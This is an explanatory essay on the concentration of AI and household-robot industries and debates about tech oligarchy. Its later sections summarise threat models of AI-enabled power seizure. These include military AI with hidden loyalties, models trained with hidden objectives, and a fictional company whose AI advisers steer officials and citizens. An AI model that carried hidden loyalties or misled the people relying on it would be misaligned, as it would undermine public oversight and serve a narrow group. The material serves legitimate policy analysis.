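# Concentrated control over AI and household robots, and the risk of rule by technology firms

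## The parts of the industry and the meaning of oligarchy

Control over AI and household robots is concentrated when a few companies own most of what an automated home depends on, from the chips and AI models to the machines and the services that keep them running. Economists have long studied how a few dominant sellers affect prices and choice, and political theorists since Aristotle have asked what happens to a state when the rich govern it. The debate about AI and robots joins the two subjects. Some writers fear that a handful of firms will own the machines that do most work, keep the proceeds and use them to effectively govern. Others expect competition to lower prices until households get most of the benefit, and some think a few well-supervised companies are safer than many unsupervised ones.

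### The layers of the industry

A different company can control each stage of selling and running a household robot. Suppose someone asks a humanoid robot to clear the kitchen table. The robot's cameras film the room, and a model trained on movement turns the pictures and the request into commands for the motors. A larger general-purpose AI model, often running on specialised chips in a distant data centre, may first break the request into steps. The maker's servers hold the customer's account and send out software updates. The customer found the robot in a shop, probably online, and manages it through a phone app.

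| Layer | What control of it gives a company | Firms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Say over who gets the processors that train and run AI models | Nvidia and AMD (design), TSMC (manufacture) |
| Data centres | Say over who may rent compute, the processing power AI needs, and at what price | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| AI models | Access to the software that understands speech and plans a task | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
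| Robot model | The range of objects and chores a machine can handle | Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence, Nvidia |
| Robot body | Hardware, spare parts and repair | Roborock (vacuum cleaners), 1X and Unitree (humanoids) |
| Software service | Accounts, updates, stored data and the ability to switch functions off | Usually the robot maker, such as 1X or Roborock |
| Shop or app | What customers see first, and a commission on sales | Amazon, Apple, Google |

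AI developers are companies that train general-purpose models, and frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A robot company that uses one does not need to ask the developer for permission, though it still needs chips. Hyperscalers are the owners of very large data centres, usually listed as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

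Some machines make a household more dependent on the upper rows of the table than others. A robot vacuum cleaner navigates with modest programs on its own processor, and would keep working if every frontier model became unavailable. A humanoid that takes spoken orders and handles unfamiliar objects depends on nearly every layer.

Most household robots today are vacuum cleaners. The first humanoids for the home have only just gone on sale or for rent, and they are clumsy. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, describes the best-known of them, the Neo, which is made by the Norwegian-American company 1X and costs $20,000. 1X promises that it will fold laundry and load the dishwasher. For tricky tasks, an employee in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. The employee sees what the robot sees inside the house, and the software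 can later learn from a recording of the session. More than 50 companies are developing humanoids, yet the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, thinks useful and widely accepted home androids may be 20 years off. Because the market barely exists, the number of companies entering it is weak evidence about who will control it once it matures. Sandoval also notes that robots improve with data from real homes, which could favour whichever firm places the most robots in homes.

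### Five economic terms

Market concentration is how much of a market a few firms hold. If two supermarkets sell 90% of a town's groceries, the town's grocery market is concentrated, even if many corner shops share the rest.

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It takes each firm's market share in per cent, squares it and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four firms with 25 per cent each score 2,500 in total. If one firm has 70 per cent and three have 10 per cent each, the total is 5,200, because squaring gives the large share extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is four in the second example and slightly fewer than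 two in the third. American antitrust agencies, in their 2023 merger guidelines, treat a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The score depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. A firm may look dominant if the market is humanoid robots, but negligible if it includes all household robots.

In economics, rent is income above what was needed to bring a product to market, not the monthly fee for hiring a robot. If a robot service costs $100 a month to provide, including a normal return to investors, and the firm can charge $300 because no other firm is allowed to offer it, then $200 is rent. High profits alone do not prove that rent exists, since some of them may make up for years of losses or compensate for the risk of failure.

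Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep customers with a supplier they would otherwise leave. Switching costs are the money, time or data a customer loses by changing. For example, a household might save $30 a month with a rival's robot but lose $600 on the old machine and its accessories. Switching would save it money overall only if it used the new robot for more than 20 months. The strength of lock-in therefore depends on how long customers expect to use the new product, as well as on the terms the seller sets.

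Vertical integration means that one firm owns several stages of production. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs data centres, trains general-purpose models and robot models, and operates an app store. Integration can lower costs, because the firm doesn't pay a margin to an outside supplier at every stage. It can also let a firm that is strong at one stage withhold what its rivals need at another.

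### Oligarchy, tech oligarchy and broligarchy

Aristotle sorted governments by how many people rule and whose good they serve. He called rule by a few for the common good "aristocracy" and rule by a few for the benefit of the wealthy "oligarchy". He saw that a state ruled by a rich majority would be difficult to classify under this scheme, but answered that it would still be an oligarchy because rule based on wealth defines oligarchy. Oligarchies have few rulers because the rich are few nearly everywhere.

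In later usage, "oligarchy" often meant rule by any small group, wealthy or not. Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, has tried to restore wealth to the definition. In an interview with Omar Ocampo of the Institute for Policy Studies, he gives Aristotle's original meaning as "rule by the wealthy few". Winters's 2011 book, as quoted in a review in La Vie des idées, defines oligarchs as people who command huge material resources that they can use to defend or increase their personal wealth or exclusive social position. It defines oligarchy as "the politics of wealth defense by materially endowed actors".

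These definitions separate oligarchs from elites. In FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters classes Gandhi and Martin Luther King as elites because their power came from the admiration of millions. He also counts dictators and drug lords as elites, though of a nastier kind. Oligarchs get their power from money and don't need anyone's consent. One person can be both, as when a billionaire wins an election. Winters also allows that oligarchs may stay out of politics entirely and let others defend their wealth.

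Winters's *Oligarchy* (2011) distinguishes four forms of oligarchy by who supplies the force that protects property. In the most primitive, the warring oligarchy, each rich man keeps his own fighters. *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011), a commentary on the legal blog Balkinization, traces this form from medieval Europe to the Appalachian feuds over mines and timber. In a ruling oligarchy, armed oligarchs govern together, and in a sultanistic one, a single oligarch protects the rest. In a civil oligarchy, the oligarchs have disarmed, and an impersonal state enforces their property rights through law. Winters considers the United States a civil oligarchy. The book's preface contrasts Crassus, who spent a fortune to become consul of Rome because his wealth depended on holding the office, with Michael Bloomberg, whose wealth would have been just as safe had he never been mayor of New York.

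Much of the later disagreement depends on how strictly oligarchy is defined. Under Winters's definition, a country with free elections can be an oligarchy, and a successful campaign by billionaires for a tax loophole is oligarchic politics. Aristotle's definition requires the wealthy to govern. Scholars consulted for *Is the United States turning into an oligarchy?* (Putterman, 2025) took positions between the two. Graeme Robertson of the University of North Carolina said that oligarchy and democracy can exist together, and that the test is whether the billionaires around a government rule for their own enrichment. Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found the word too broad for a simple verdict of true or false. Evidence of lobbying can therefore meet Winters's definition without settling whether the wealthy govern.

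Most modern readers associated the word with Russia. According to Michigan Public (2025), "oligarchs" entered everyday Russian speech in the 1990s, when a few very rich men grew close to the state. On Ideastream Public Media (2025), Winters recalled a student who announced on the first day of class that "Russia has oligarchs and the United States has rich people."

The writer Joel Kotkin was early in applying the word "oligarch" to Silicon Valley, in a California newspaper column titled *Entrepreneurs Turn Oligarchs* (Kotkin, 2013). Two years later, *The New Masters of the Universe* (Kotkin, 2015) called "the tech oligarchs" an incipient ruling class, though one whose rise might yet slow or reverse. President Joe Biden spread the idea widely in January 2025, when he warned in his farewell address that an oligarchy was taking shape in America. The legal scholar Julie Cohen has since developed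 "tech oligarchy" into a theory. Her article *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* attributes the power of the men who dominate the largest platform companies partly to inventive use of corporate governance law. Discussions of powerful "firms" tend to omit this step, but an oligarch is a person, and a company's wealth becomes a person's political resource only if that person owns or controls enough of the company.

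"Broligarchy" combines "oligarchy" with "bro", slang for a certain kind of self-confident young man. The word-history site Wordorigins, in its entry *broligarchy* (2024), found the term in a tweet of December 2009 and in a 2011 complaint about a beer-pong table, neither connected to technology. Merriam-Webster credits the technology sense to the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who wrote in July 2024 of "a new super-class of broligarchs" courting Donald Trump. Cadwalladr made it popular, but Wordorigins found a 2018 tweet calling Elon Musk a "Broligarch". By the end of 2024, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defined a broligarch as a very rich and politically influential man in digital technology. The sociologist Alison Phipps, in *Conceptualising broligarchy* (2026), describes a small super-elite that combines extraordinary wealth with control of infrastructure and communication.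 Her description fits the worry about household robots better than a definition based on wealth alone, since a robot maker would have machines in people's homes as well as wealth.

Some people who are called oligarchs reject the label. Alisher Usmanov, an Uzbek-born metals magnate under European Union sanctions, told an interviewer that those who call him an oligarch only show their ignorance, because he made his fortune on the open market without favours from the state (bne IntelliNews, *Usmanov says he's no oligarch, focusing his efforts on Uzbekistan now*). His objection assumes that an oligarch is someone who got rich through government. It doesn't apply to Winters's definition, which does not depend on where the money came from.

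American technology billionaires accused of being oligarchs have mostly responded without disputing the word. After Senator Bernie Sanders spoke of Musk and his "oligarch friends" profiting from AI and robotics, Musk called himself "a maker, not a taker" in posts collected in Fox Business' *Elon Musk calls himself a 'maker,' slamming politicians like Bernie Sanders*. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told Fox News that "success is not villainy", according to Ecarma's openly hostile report, *Bezos defends landlords on Fox News* (2026). Both men defend how they earned their wealth but don't address how it can be used in politics. Reason's *Biden's Farewell F-You to Elon Musk* makes a sharper complaint, that Biden recognized the tech oligarchy only once its members had stopped listening to him.

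Asked in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* whether America is a democracy or an oligarchy, the investor Marc Andreessen chose oligarchy, but not as an accusation. He said every society in history has been one, because small groups can organise and large majorities cannot. This is the "iron law of oligarchy" of the early twentieth-century sociologist Robert Michels, which covers organised minorities of any kind, including party officials and union leaders. Winters would call most of them elites rather than oligarchs. Even if Michels was right, it would still be an open question whether a particular minority is in charge because of its wealth, and whether voters can remove it.

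### The argument as a chain

The case against the technology firms runs through five claims:

1. A few firms control the technology.
2. Their customers cannot leave.
3. The firms therefore keep the gains from automation.
4. Those gains buy political power.
5. That power protects the firms from competitors, regulators and taxes.

The fifth claim leads back to the first, and this loop would make the arrangement last. Winters describes the same loop in general terms in the interview with FORO, where he says more wealth brings more power "in a constant cycle".

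Each link can hold or fail independently of the others. Customers might switch freely among robot makers even if only three share the whole market, or be unable to leave the one they bought from even if there are thirty. A firm with captive customers may still earn little if its chip supplier takes the profit through high prices or a legislature taxes it away. Rich companies also lose political fights, sometimes to other rich companies. Influence over a government does not guarantee its protection, and several Russian oligarchs had such influence before Vladimir Putin had them arrested or drove them abroad.

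A chain like this is weaker than it seems when read as a list. If each of the five links had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The chances are surely not independent, because a firm that escapes competition can more easily keep its customers and its profits, and this raises the figure.

Oligarchy could also arise even if one step in this argument fails. Musk says that almost all of his wealth consists of Tesla and SpaceX shares. Share prices rise on expected profits as well as present ones, so investors' hopes for robots can enrich an owner and fund political activity years before any robot makes a profit. Owning a social network also brings influence that doesn't depend on household robots. Showing that customers can easily change robots would therefore weaken this argument without ruling out other routes to oligarchy.

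People in this debate hold four positions. Those who think technology firms are becoming an oligarchy believe a few owners have already begun to turn their wealth into political power. Those who worry that the public will lose its bargaining power argue that governments and employers have had to listen to ordinary people because they needed their labour, and that automation will end this need. Those who trust competition expect rivals, imitators and falling prices to stop this process early and pass most of the gains to customers. Those who favour few developers under public control accept concentration in the most powerful AI because they think a government can supervise a handful of companies but not hundreds.

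## The case that technology firms are becoming an oligarchy

Economics textbooks long treated companies as having no political power and obeying rules that others had written. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales accepted this as a description of small competitive firms but not of giant corporations, which help to write the rules. He warned of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which money buys political power, which is then used to make more money.

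### Zingales's loop, step by step

The loop starts with market power. According to ProMarket, a blog of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, firms in highly competitive markets have little reason to seek political influence and little money to spend on it. Suppose a change in the law would be worth $10 million a year to an industry and would cost $1 million to obtain. A firm with 1 per cent of the market would gain only $100,000 a year and wouldn't pay for it, but a firm with 60 per cent would gain $6 million a year.

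A dominant firm can also influence officials without cash bribes, which are illegal and relatively rare. Zingales stresses the unspoken promise of a good job after public office, which is credible only from a firm that will still exist in ten years. He notes that at the peak of the financial crisis, Citigroup's offers were worth little because the bank might not have survived, while JPMorgan Chase's were worth a lot. A firm also gains influence more easily if it employs most of the specialists in a field, presents its interest as a noble cause, or shapes its image through advertising, research funding and ownership of media.

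Market power also gives a firm a motive to seek political influence, because a more dominant firm has more to lose if an angry public or a rival interest group persuades politicians to take its profits. Zingales thinks politicians can do this most easily when the firm owes its position to luck or an early start rather than skill, because taking the profits would then do little harm to the economy.

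Finally, the firm uses its influence to block competitors, which increases its market power and starts the loop again. One of Zingales's examples is the East India Company, founded in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the East India Company's stockholders bought enough of the new company's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly. Through lobbying and bribes, it extended its monopoly from 15 years to 233, until it lost the last part, the tea trade, in 1833.

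Zingales's modern cases are less conclusive. In 1998 Citicorp merged with the insurer Travelers to form Citigroup, although the law barred banks from merging with insurers. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, urged fellow Democrats to change the law, left office in July 1999 and joined Citigroup that October for $15 million a year, with no operating duties. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove a bargain. Zingales also wonders whether Google's access to the White House contributed to the Federal Trade Commission's decision to drop an antitrust case that the commission's own staff had supported. He cites 427 visits by employees of Google and associated entities, but that count runs to October 2015, well after the commission closed the case in January 2013. He argues that nobody would measure the Mafia's influence by the bribes it pays, and that researchers should likewise judge companies'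 influence by what they obtain rather than by how little they spend on lobbying.

Size alone does not start the loop. Zingales accepts temporary market power, because the hope of it drives much innovation, and worries only when firms put their effort into lobbying instead. How far the loop goes depends on five features of a country:

- whether political power rests on soldiers or on votes
- whether the media are free of corporate as well as government control
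- how election campaigns get their money
- how independent prosecutors and judges are
- whether the prevailing ideology favours or resists domination by business

He thought three changes had strengthened American corporations over the previous thirty years. Firms had grown larger, regulation had become complex enough for insiders to tilt it in their favour, and Democrats had lost their hostility to big business. He did not want business silenced, because a state may seize what it likes if property has no strong defenders. He favoured a "goldilocks" balance between the state and business, and thought Scandinavia and the postwar United States had come close to it. Americans had already restored that balance once, through reforms from a 1907 ban on corporate donations to federal candidates to Franklin Roosevelt's antitrust campaign.

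### How the very rich defend their wealth

Companies usually avoid taking sides in elections for fear of offending half their customers. Zingales notes that Donald Trump won in 2016 without the endorsement of any of the hundred largest American corporations. Rich individuals are less cautious. Jeffrey Winters, who defines oligarchs by their wealth, explains how they protect that wealth in countries where everyone can vote.

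Democracies often pass progressive taxes, and the rich then hire lawyers, accountants, wealth managers and lobbyists to defeat them. In the interview with FORO, Winters calls these professionals the "Wealth Defense Industry". They obtain loopholes and move money to places where tax authorities can't see it. He cites estimates that $30–40 trillion is hidden this way. He argues that large countries could easily close small, defenceless tax havens, and that only oligarchic power explains why the havens survive. His conclusion goes too far, since large countries also compete for capital and often fail to act together.

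Winters's evidence on enforcement is more specific. According to Prospect's *Democracy's terrible secret*, a review of his 2026 book *The Blind Spot*, the tax lawyer whom Richard Nixon put in charge of the Internal Revenue Service in 1973 removed a question about foreign accounts from the tax form. He also quashed all but one of 483 criminal tax cases against very rich Americans. Winters told Democracy Now! that Congress passed a law in 2021 to create a register of companies' true owners, but that the Treasury exempted 99.9 per cent of companies from it in March 2025.

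Krugman's *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing* describes a "downward spiral of oligarchy", in which low taxes enlarge fortunes and their owners use the added wealth to win more favourable policies. It cites an estimate that the 400 richest Americans pay an average tax rate of 24 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the whole population and 45 per cent for people with high earnings from work.

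Winters calls the American system "participatory inequality" because citizens vote and speak freely while wealth becomes more concentrated. He also thinks oligarchs are vulnerable during wars, depressions and other crises, when politicians consider measures they would normally dismiss. Most oligarchs therefore prefer to stay out of sight, since people resent a visible ruler more than an impersonal market.

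Technology billionaires appeared openly at Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) reports that some observers saw them as owners who had used political influence to protect their monopolies, while others saw them as men whom the Republican Party had tamed and who had come to pay tribute. The second interpretation counts against the claim that these men govern, though paying a ruler for protection would still count as wealth defence under Winters's definition.

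### Who chooses what the technology is for

People who own a technology also influence what engineers build with it. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that inventors can design machines to replace workers or to make workers more useful, and that the choice reflects the interests and beliefs of whoever has the power to make it. In the early decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, factory owners grew rich while wages barely rose. Workers gained a larger share only later, with the help of unions, a wider vote and new kinds of jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that a small group of technology leaders now makes these choices for everyone, partly because politicians and journalists find the group's vision of progress persuasive. In home care, for example, engineers could design a robot to help a paid carer lift a patient or to replace the carer.

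Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, explains why so few firms own the technology. In *The Market Power of Technology* (2023), he argues that patents and trade secrets give an innovator a temporary monopoly, which the firm extends by improving its product and buying rivals, so it has an advantage when the next round of innovation begins. He says market power rose in the late nineteenth century, fell after the New Deal reforms and has risen again since the 1980s. Like Zingales, he concludes that how long it lasts depends on government policy.

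The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made the same kind of argument about AI in *Artificial Power* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic had seemed likely to disrupt the largest technology companies, but OpenAI came to depend on money from Microsoft, and Anthropic on money from Amazon and Google. The same companies also control most of the data centres and most of the ways to reach customers that a new developer needs. When the American government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. The institute took the offer as evidence of this dependence, but the evidence is weak because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

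The institute also complains that companies use AI mostly "on us, not by us", as when an employer screens applicants or a shop sets a different price for each customer. The institute doubted that AI worked well or would find profitable uses, but progress since 2025 has made those doubts outdated. It also said that its argument about power held whether or not the technology worked, and better systems make that argument more pressing.

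### Routes into policymaking

Lobbying is only one way for a firm to influence policy. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) studies the others using a framework from the political scientist John Kingdon. In Kingdon's account, policy changes when three "streams" meet: a problem that people take seriously, a workable solution and favourable politics. Different people usually supply each one. Academics and journalists draw attention to problems, officials and consultants devise solutions, and politicians judge the public mood.

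Large technology firms now take part in all three. According to Khanal and colleagues, these firms hire leading researchers, fund universities and advertise in the press, which can limit criticism. They offer governments ready-made technical solutions that are cheap to adopt because the firms already own the infrastructure. They also finance politicians, hire former officials and run the platforms on which people discuss politics. In a country with too few carers for the elderly, a robot maker could fund research on the shortage, promote its robots as the solution and lobby for a subsidy.

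Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) went further and described Big Tech firms as "super policy entrepreneurs" (*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*). A policy entrepreneur works to get a favoured policy adopted. A "super" one does so in every stream of the policy process, at every stage from setting the agenda to evaluating the results, and in many fields at once. Oil companies, by contrast, mostly concern themselves with policies that affect their own industry. Khanal and colleagues present the super policy entrepreneur as an ideal type that real firms only approximate, and say its effects depend on political institutions.

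Araz Taeihagh told the National University of Singapore that his team had expected more clashes between governments and technology firms. The university's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* reports that the team instead found "symbiosis", because governments want AI for their own work. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian institute oiip, calls the American version a "privatization-dependency loop", in which companies that run the government's computing gain leverage over the next round of policy and contracts. Even so, Taeihagh says public backlash can still stop technology firms.

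Technology firms can set some rules without a legislature. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, a United Nations trade economist, argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that "market power can evolve into rule-setting power", because a company that controls a widely used AI model decides who may use it, for what and at what price.

### Technofeudalism and Morozov's objection

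The most radical critics think technology firms have already replaced capitalism. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argued in *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (2025) that these firms own a new kind of capital, "cloud capital". It consists of algorithms, data centres and cables, which the firms use to learn what people want and steer what they buy. When someone searches for an espresso machine on Amazon, its algorithm selects which sellers they see, and Amazon keeps up to 40 per cent of the price. The machines' makers accept this because few buyers would find them otherwise. Varoufakis calls these payments "cloud rent" and compares them to what medieval lords charged for the use of land. He says that Henry Ford's capital made cars, while Amazon's produces only power over buyers and sellers. This leaves out the value of finding a product quickly and having it delivered.

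In a capitalist market, competition forces firms to invest and become more productive. The French economist Cédric Durand thinks digital platforms weaken this pressure because data is worth most when combined with the platform and users that generate it, so customers and rivals cannot simply take it elsewhere. In his view, platform owners then invest in "predation", or capturing what others have produced.

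In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, Evgeny Morozov objected that the technology firms are ordinary capitalists. The owner of a waterfall can collect rent without doing any work, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its research and development spending from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020, and Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020. Indexing the web is expensive, but a rich competitor could do it, and Morozov doesn't regard high costs as a source of rent. He also thinks the feudal comparison hides the role of the American state, whose military and surveillance spending helped to build Silicon Valley.

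Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, replies that feudal lords also spent heavily to outdo one another, on castles and wars. He points out that private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States had not recovered from its fall after 2008, although technology firms were investing enormous sums. He blames the "digital tribute" that other businesses pay these firms, though he admits that inequality, finance and government policy also matter. The timing alone can't separate these causes. Taeihagh also attributes about half of American growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on AI infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with Durand's claim that more investment by technology firms means less investment in the whole economy.

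The argument that technology firms are becoming an oligarchy doesn't depend on calling them feudal. Morozov and Durand agree that the firms lock in users, buy challengers and spend fortunes on lawmakers. Their disagreement matters more for what would weaken the firms. If high costs are the main barrier to competition, a rich enough competitor can overcome it, but if the barrier is the firms' control of data and customers, money may not be enough.

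### What a robot's maker would know, decide and charge

These critics write mainly about online platforms and AI models, so their claims about household robots are mostly implied. A robot that cleans and cooks would give its maker far more information than a shopping site has. Its cameras could record the layout of a home, the medicines on a shelf and who visits. In Varoufakis's terms, the household would be training the robot every day while also paying for it.

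The maker would also decide many small matters for the household. A robot asked to buy dishwasher tablets has to choose a brand and a shop. An update could add or remove a function, and the terms of service could forbid anyone but the maker to repair the robot. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls such control "private governance" when a company's contracts and technical choices set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate.

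A maker could charge both the household for the robot and the shops the robot buys from. A 40 per cent commission on $500 of monthly shopping would bring in $200 a month on top of any subscription. The maker could also use what it knows about each customer to set a personal price, which the AI Now Institute calls surveillance pricing. For example, it could charge more to a customer who had just broken a hip and would find it hard to cancel.

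Marcin Marciniak, who writes about human rights in the European Union, thinks the risk to rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. He does not regard large firms as a violation of rights in themselves. A robot that gets a disabled person out of bed could meet all four conditions, while a robot vacuum cleaner hardly meets the first. Marciniak therefore asks whether people can in practice understand a decision, negotiate the terms, change provider or obtain a review. A competing brand would not help someone who could not manage a week without their current robot. His framework is meant for judging particular cases and is based on a review of existing research. He does not measure how often the conditions occur.

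Marciniak's discussion of care robots complicates the case against integrated firms. These robots can make people more independent and sometimes less lonely, especially when they supplement human carers. But if one company supplies the body, another the AI model and a third the cloud service, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. He wants one identifiable institution to answer for the whole service, which may be easier to arrange when one firm supplies all three.

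A company whose robots many households relied on would also have both the motive and the means that Zingales describes. Laws on repair, camera recordings and injuries could cost it a great deal. It could threaten to withdraw its service from a country that passed them, and customers who depended on their robots might support the company.

### Why the critics expect the power to last

Dominant firms often lose their position. The economist Joseph Schumpeter expected monopolists to grow complacent until a newcomer overtook them, as Toyota later overtook General Motors. Zingales himself describes how Blockbuster's network of video shops kept competitors out until people began to rent films over the internet. If robot makers and AI developers are overtaken in the same way, perhaps none of them will stay dominant long enough to rule.

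Varoufakis answers that Schumpeter's monopolists dominated markets that newcomers could still enter, whereas Amazon owns the place where buyers and sellers meet. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that when AI start-ups succeed, they also enrich the large companies that fund them and rent them computers. Winters accepts that the famous names will be different in 20 years, as they were 20 years ago, but thinks the concentration of wealth behind them will remain. Zingales cites the East India Company, which kept its monopoly for two centuries because it could persuade the government to renew it.

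Winters's reply is the hardest to refute, but it allows for particular firms coming and going. It supports the claim that rich people as a class hold power, not that today's technology firms will keep it. Varoufakis's reply depends on newcomers having no other way to reach customers, and a robot maker can sell from its own website. The East India Company had a legal monopoly. No robot maker has one, and neither did Blockbuster, which fell. Even Google's influence did not stop American courts from later ruling, as the AI Now Institute acknowledges, that the company illegally monopolised search and parts of online advertising.

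## The case that automation removes the public's bargaining power

The East India Company needed sailors, clerks and soldiers to profit from its monopoly, and a government funded by taxes needs people who earn money. Some AI safety researchers think automation could end such dependence. An owner of enough AI and robots could run an economy and an army with little human help, and would have little reason to listen to the people who used to do that work. This worry goes further than the fear of oligarchy, because even the oligarchs Winters describes live in societies that run on other people's work.

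### What rulers have needed from the public

States have always needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need made governments more responsive. A country that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Dictators also need police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the regime.

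Voting is the visible way citizens influence a state. Kulveit and colleagues think the state's need for citizens' cooperation may matter even more, and that people underrate this need because they have never seen a state without it.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the loss of this leverage "human redundancy". They add that rulers have also depended on generals, spy chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could lead a revolt, and that loyal AI systems could replace them too. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which a small group uses AI to gain power, severely disempowers most people and entrenches itself irreversibly, so a very profitable monopoly would not qualify by itself.

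### Three routes and a made-up company

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes by which a few people could come to make all the important decisions. It begins by noting that large undertakings have needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders had to persuade those people that the work was at least acceptable. They would not have to persuade AI systems unless developers trained the systems to refuse illegal orders, which the profile recommends as one remedy.

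One route is to seize an existing institution. A coup usually needs many people to take part or stand aside, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Someone who controlled an automated army might need nobody's help. A person could gain that control if a government built military AI to obey one official rather than the law, if a developer gave it a hidden loyalty, or if an intruder took it over. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger that a small group could seize power this way. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the two assessments are not independent. According to the profile, researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but these were basic and easy to detect.

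Economic forces could have a similar effect without a coup. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. In a more extreme version, one country or company "outgrows the world". An economy that began with half of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year, while the rest grew by 3 per cent, would have 99 per cent after about 20 years. But according to the profile, the leader would need to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or roughly 0.6 per cent of world output.

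The remaining route is "epistemic interference", which means anything that stops people from understanding what is happening and organising against it. Secrecy or the speed of events could do this. People might also rely on AI advisers that favour the company that made them, and a company could tailor a lobbying campaign to each member of Congress. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the three routes and doubts it would be enough by itself.

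The profile combines the routes in a story about a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds an AI that matches human scientists at AI research, and progress accelerates. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into a secret project under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse, and citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 the American economy has tripled. The executives of the two firms could now take over openly, but they already get the decisions they want.

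Much of this story depends on choices that a government could make differently. Officials end the competition between developers to beat China, then let one supplier control the information that reaches the council. There are also no robots in the story, although an economy could hardly triple without a lot of physical work.

### AI income compared with oil income

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Silicon Valley firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because competitors wanted the same programmers. States build schools, roads and fair courts partly because these make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue.

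A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from its people's work. It has less reason to build schools, because they don't increase that income. Economists and political scientists call the resulting harm the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" once governments and companies earn most of their income from AI. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the share of revenue from AI companies rose towards these oil figures, Drago and Laine would treat it as a sign that the curse had begun.

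People often reply that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because customers will always want a human. Drago and Laine accept that parents may want human teachers, but think a government with no need for skilled workers may not pay for schools. They also expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need people in their armies and ministries, and have a reason to develop other industries since their wells will eventually run dry.

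Some oil states treat their citizens well. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person, and each kept the same autocrat from the 1970s onwards. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea reduced it only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to the credible threats of revolt their rulers faced. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

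### What oil has done to democracy

The analogy depends on the evidence about oil, which scholars dispute. Michael Ross of the University of California, Los Angeles, helped establish the idea of a political resource curse with a 2001 study, which has been cited almost 4,000 times, according to Smith and Waldner in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. They followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

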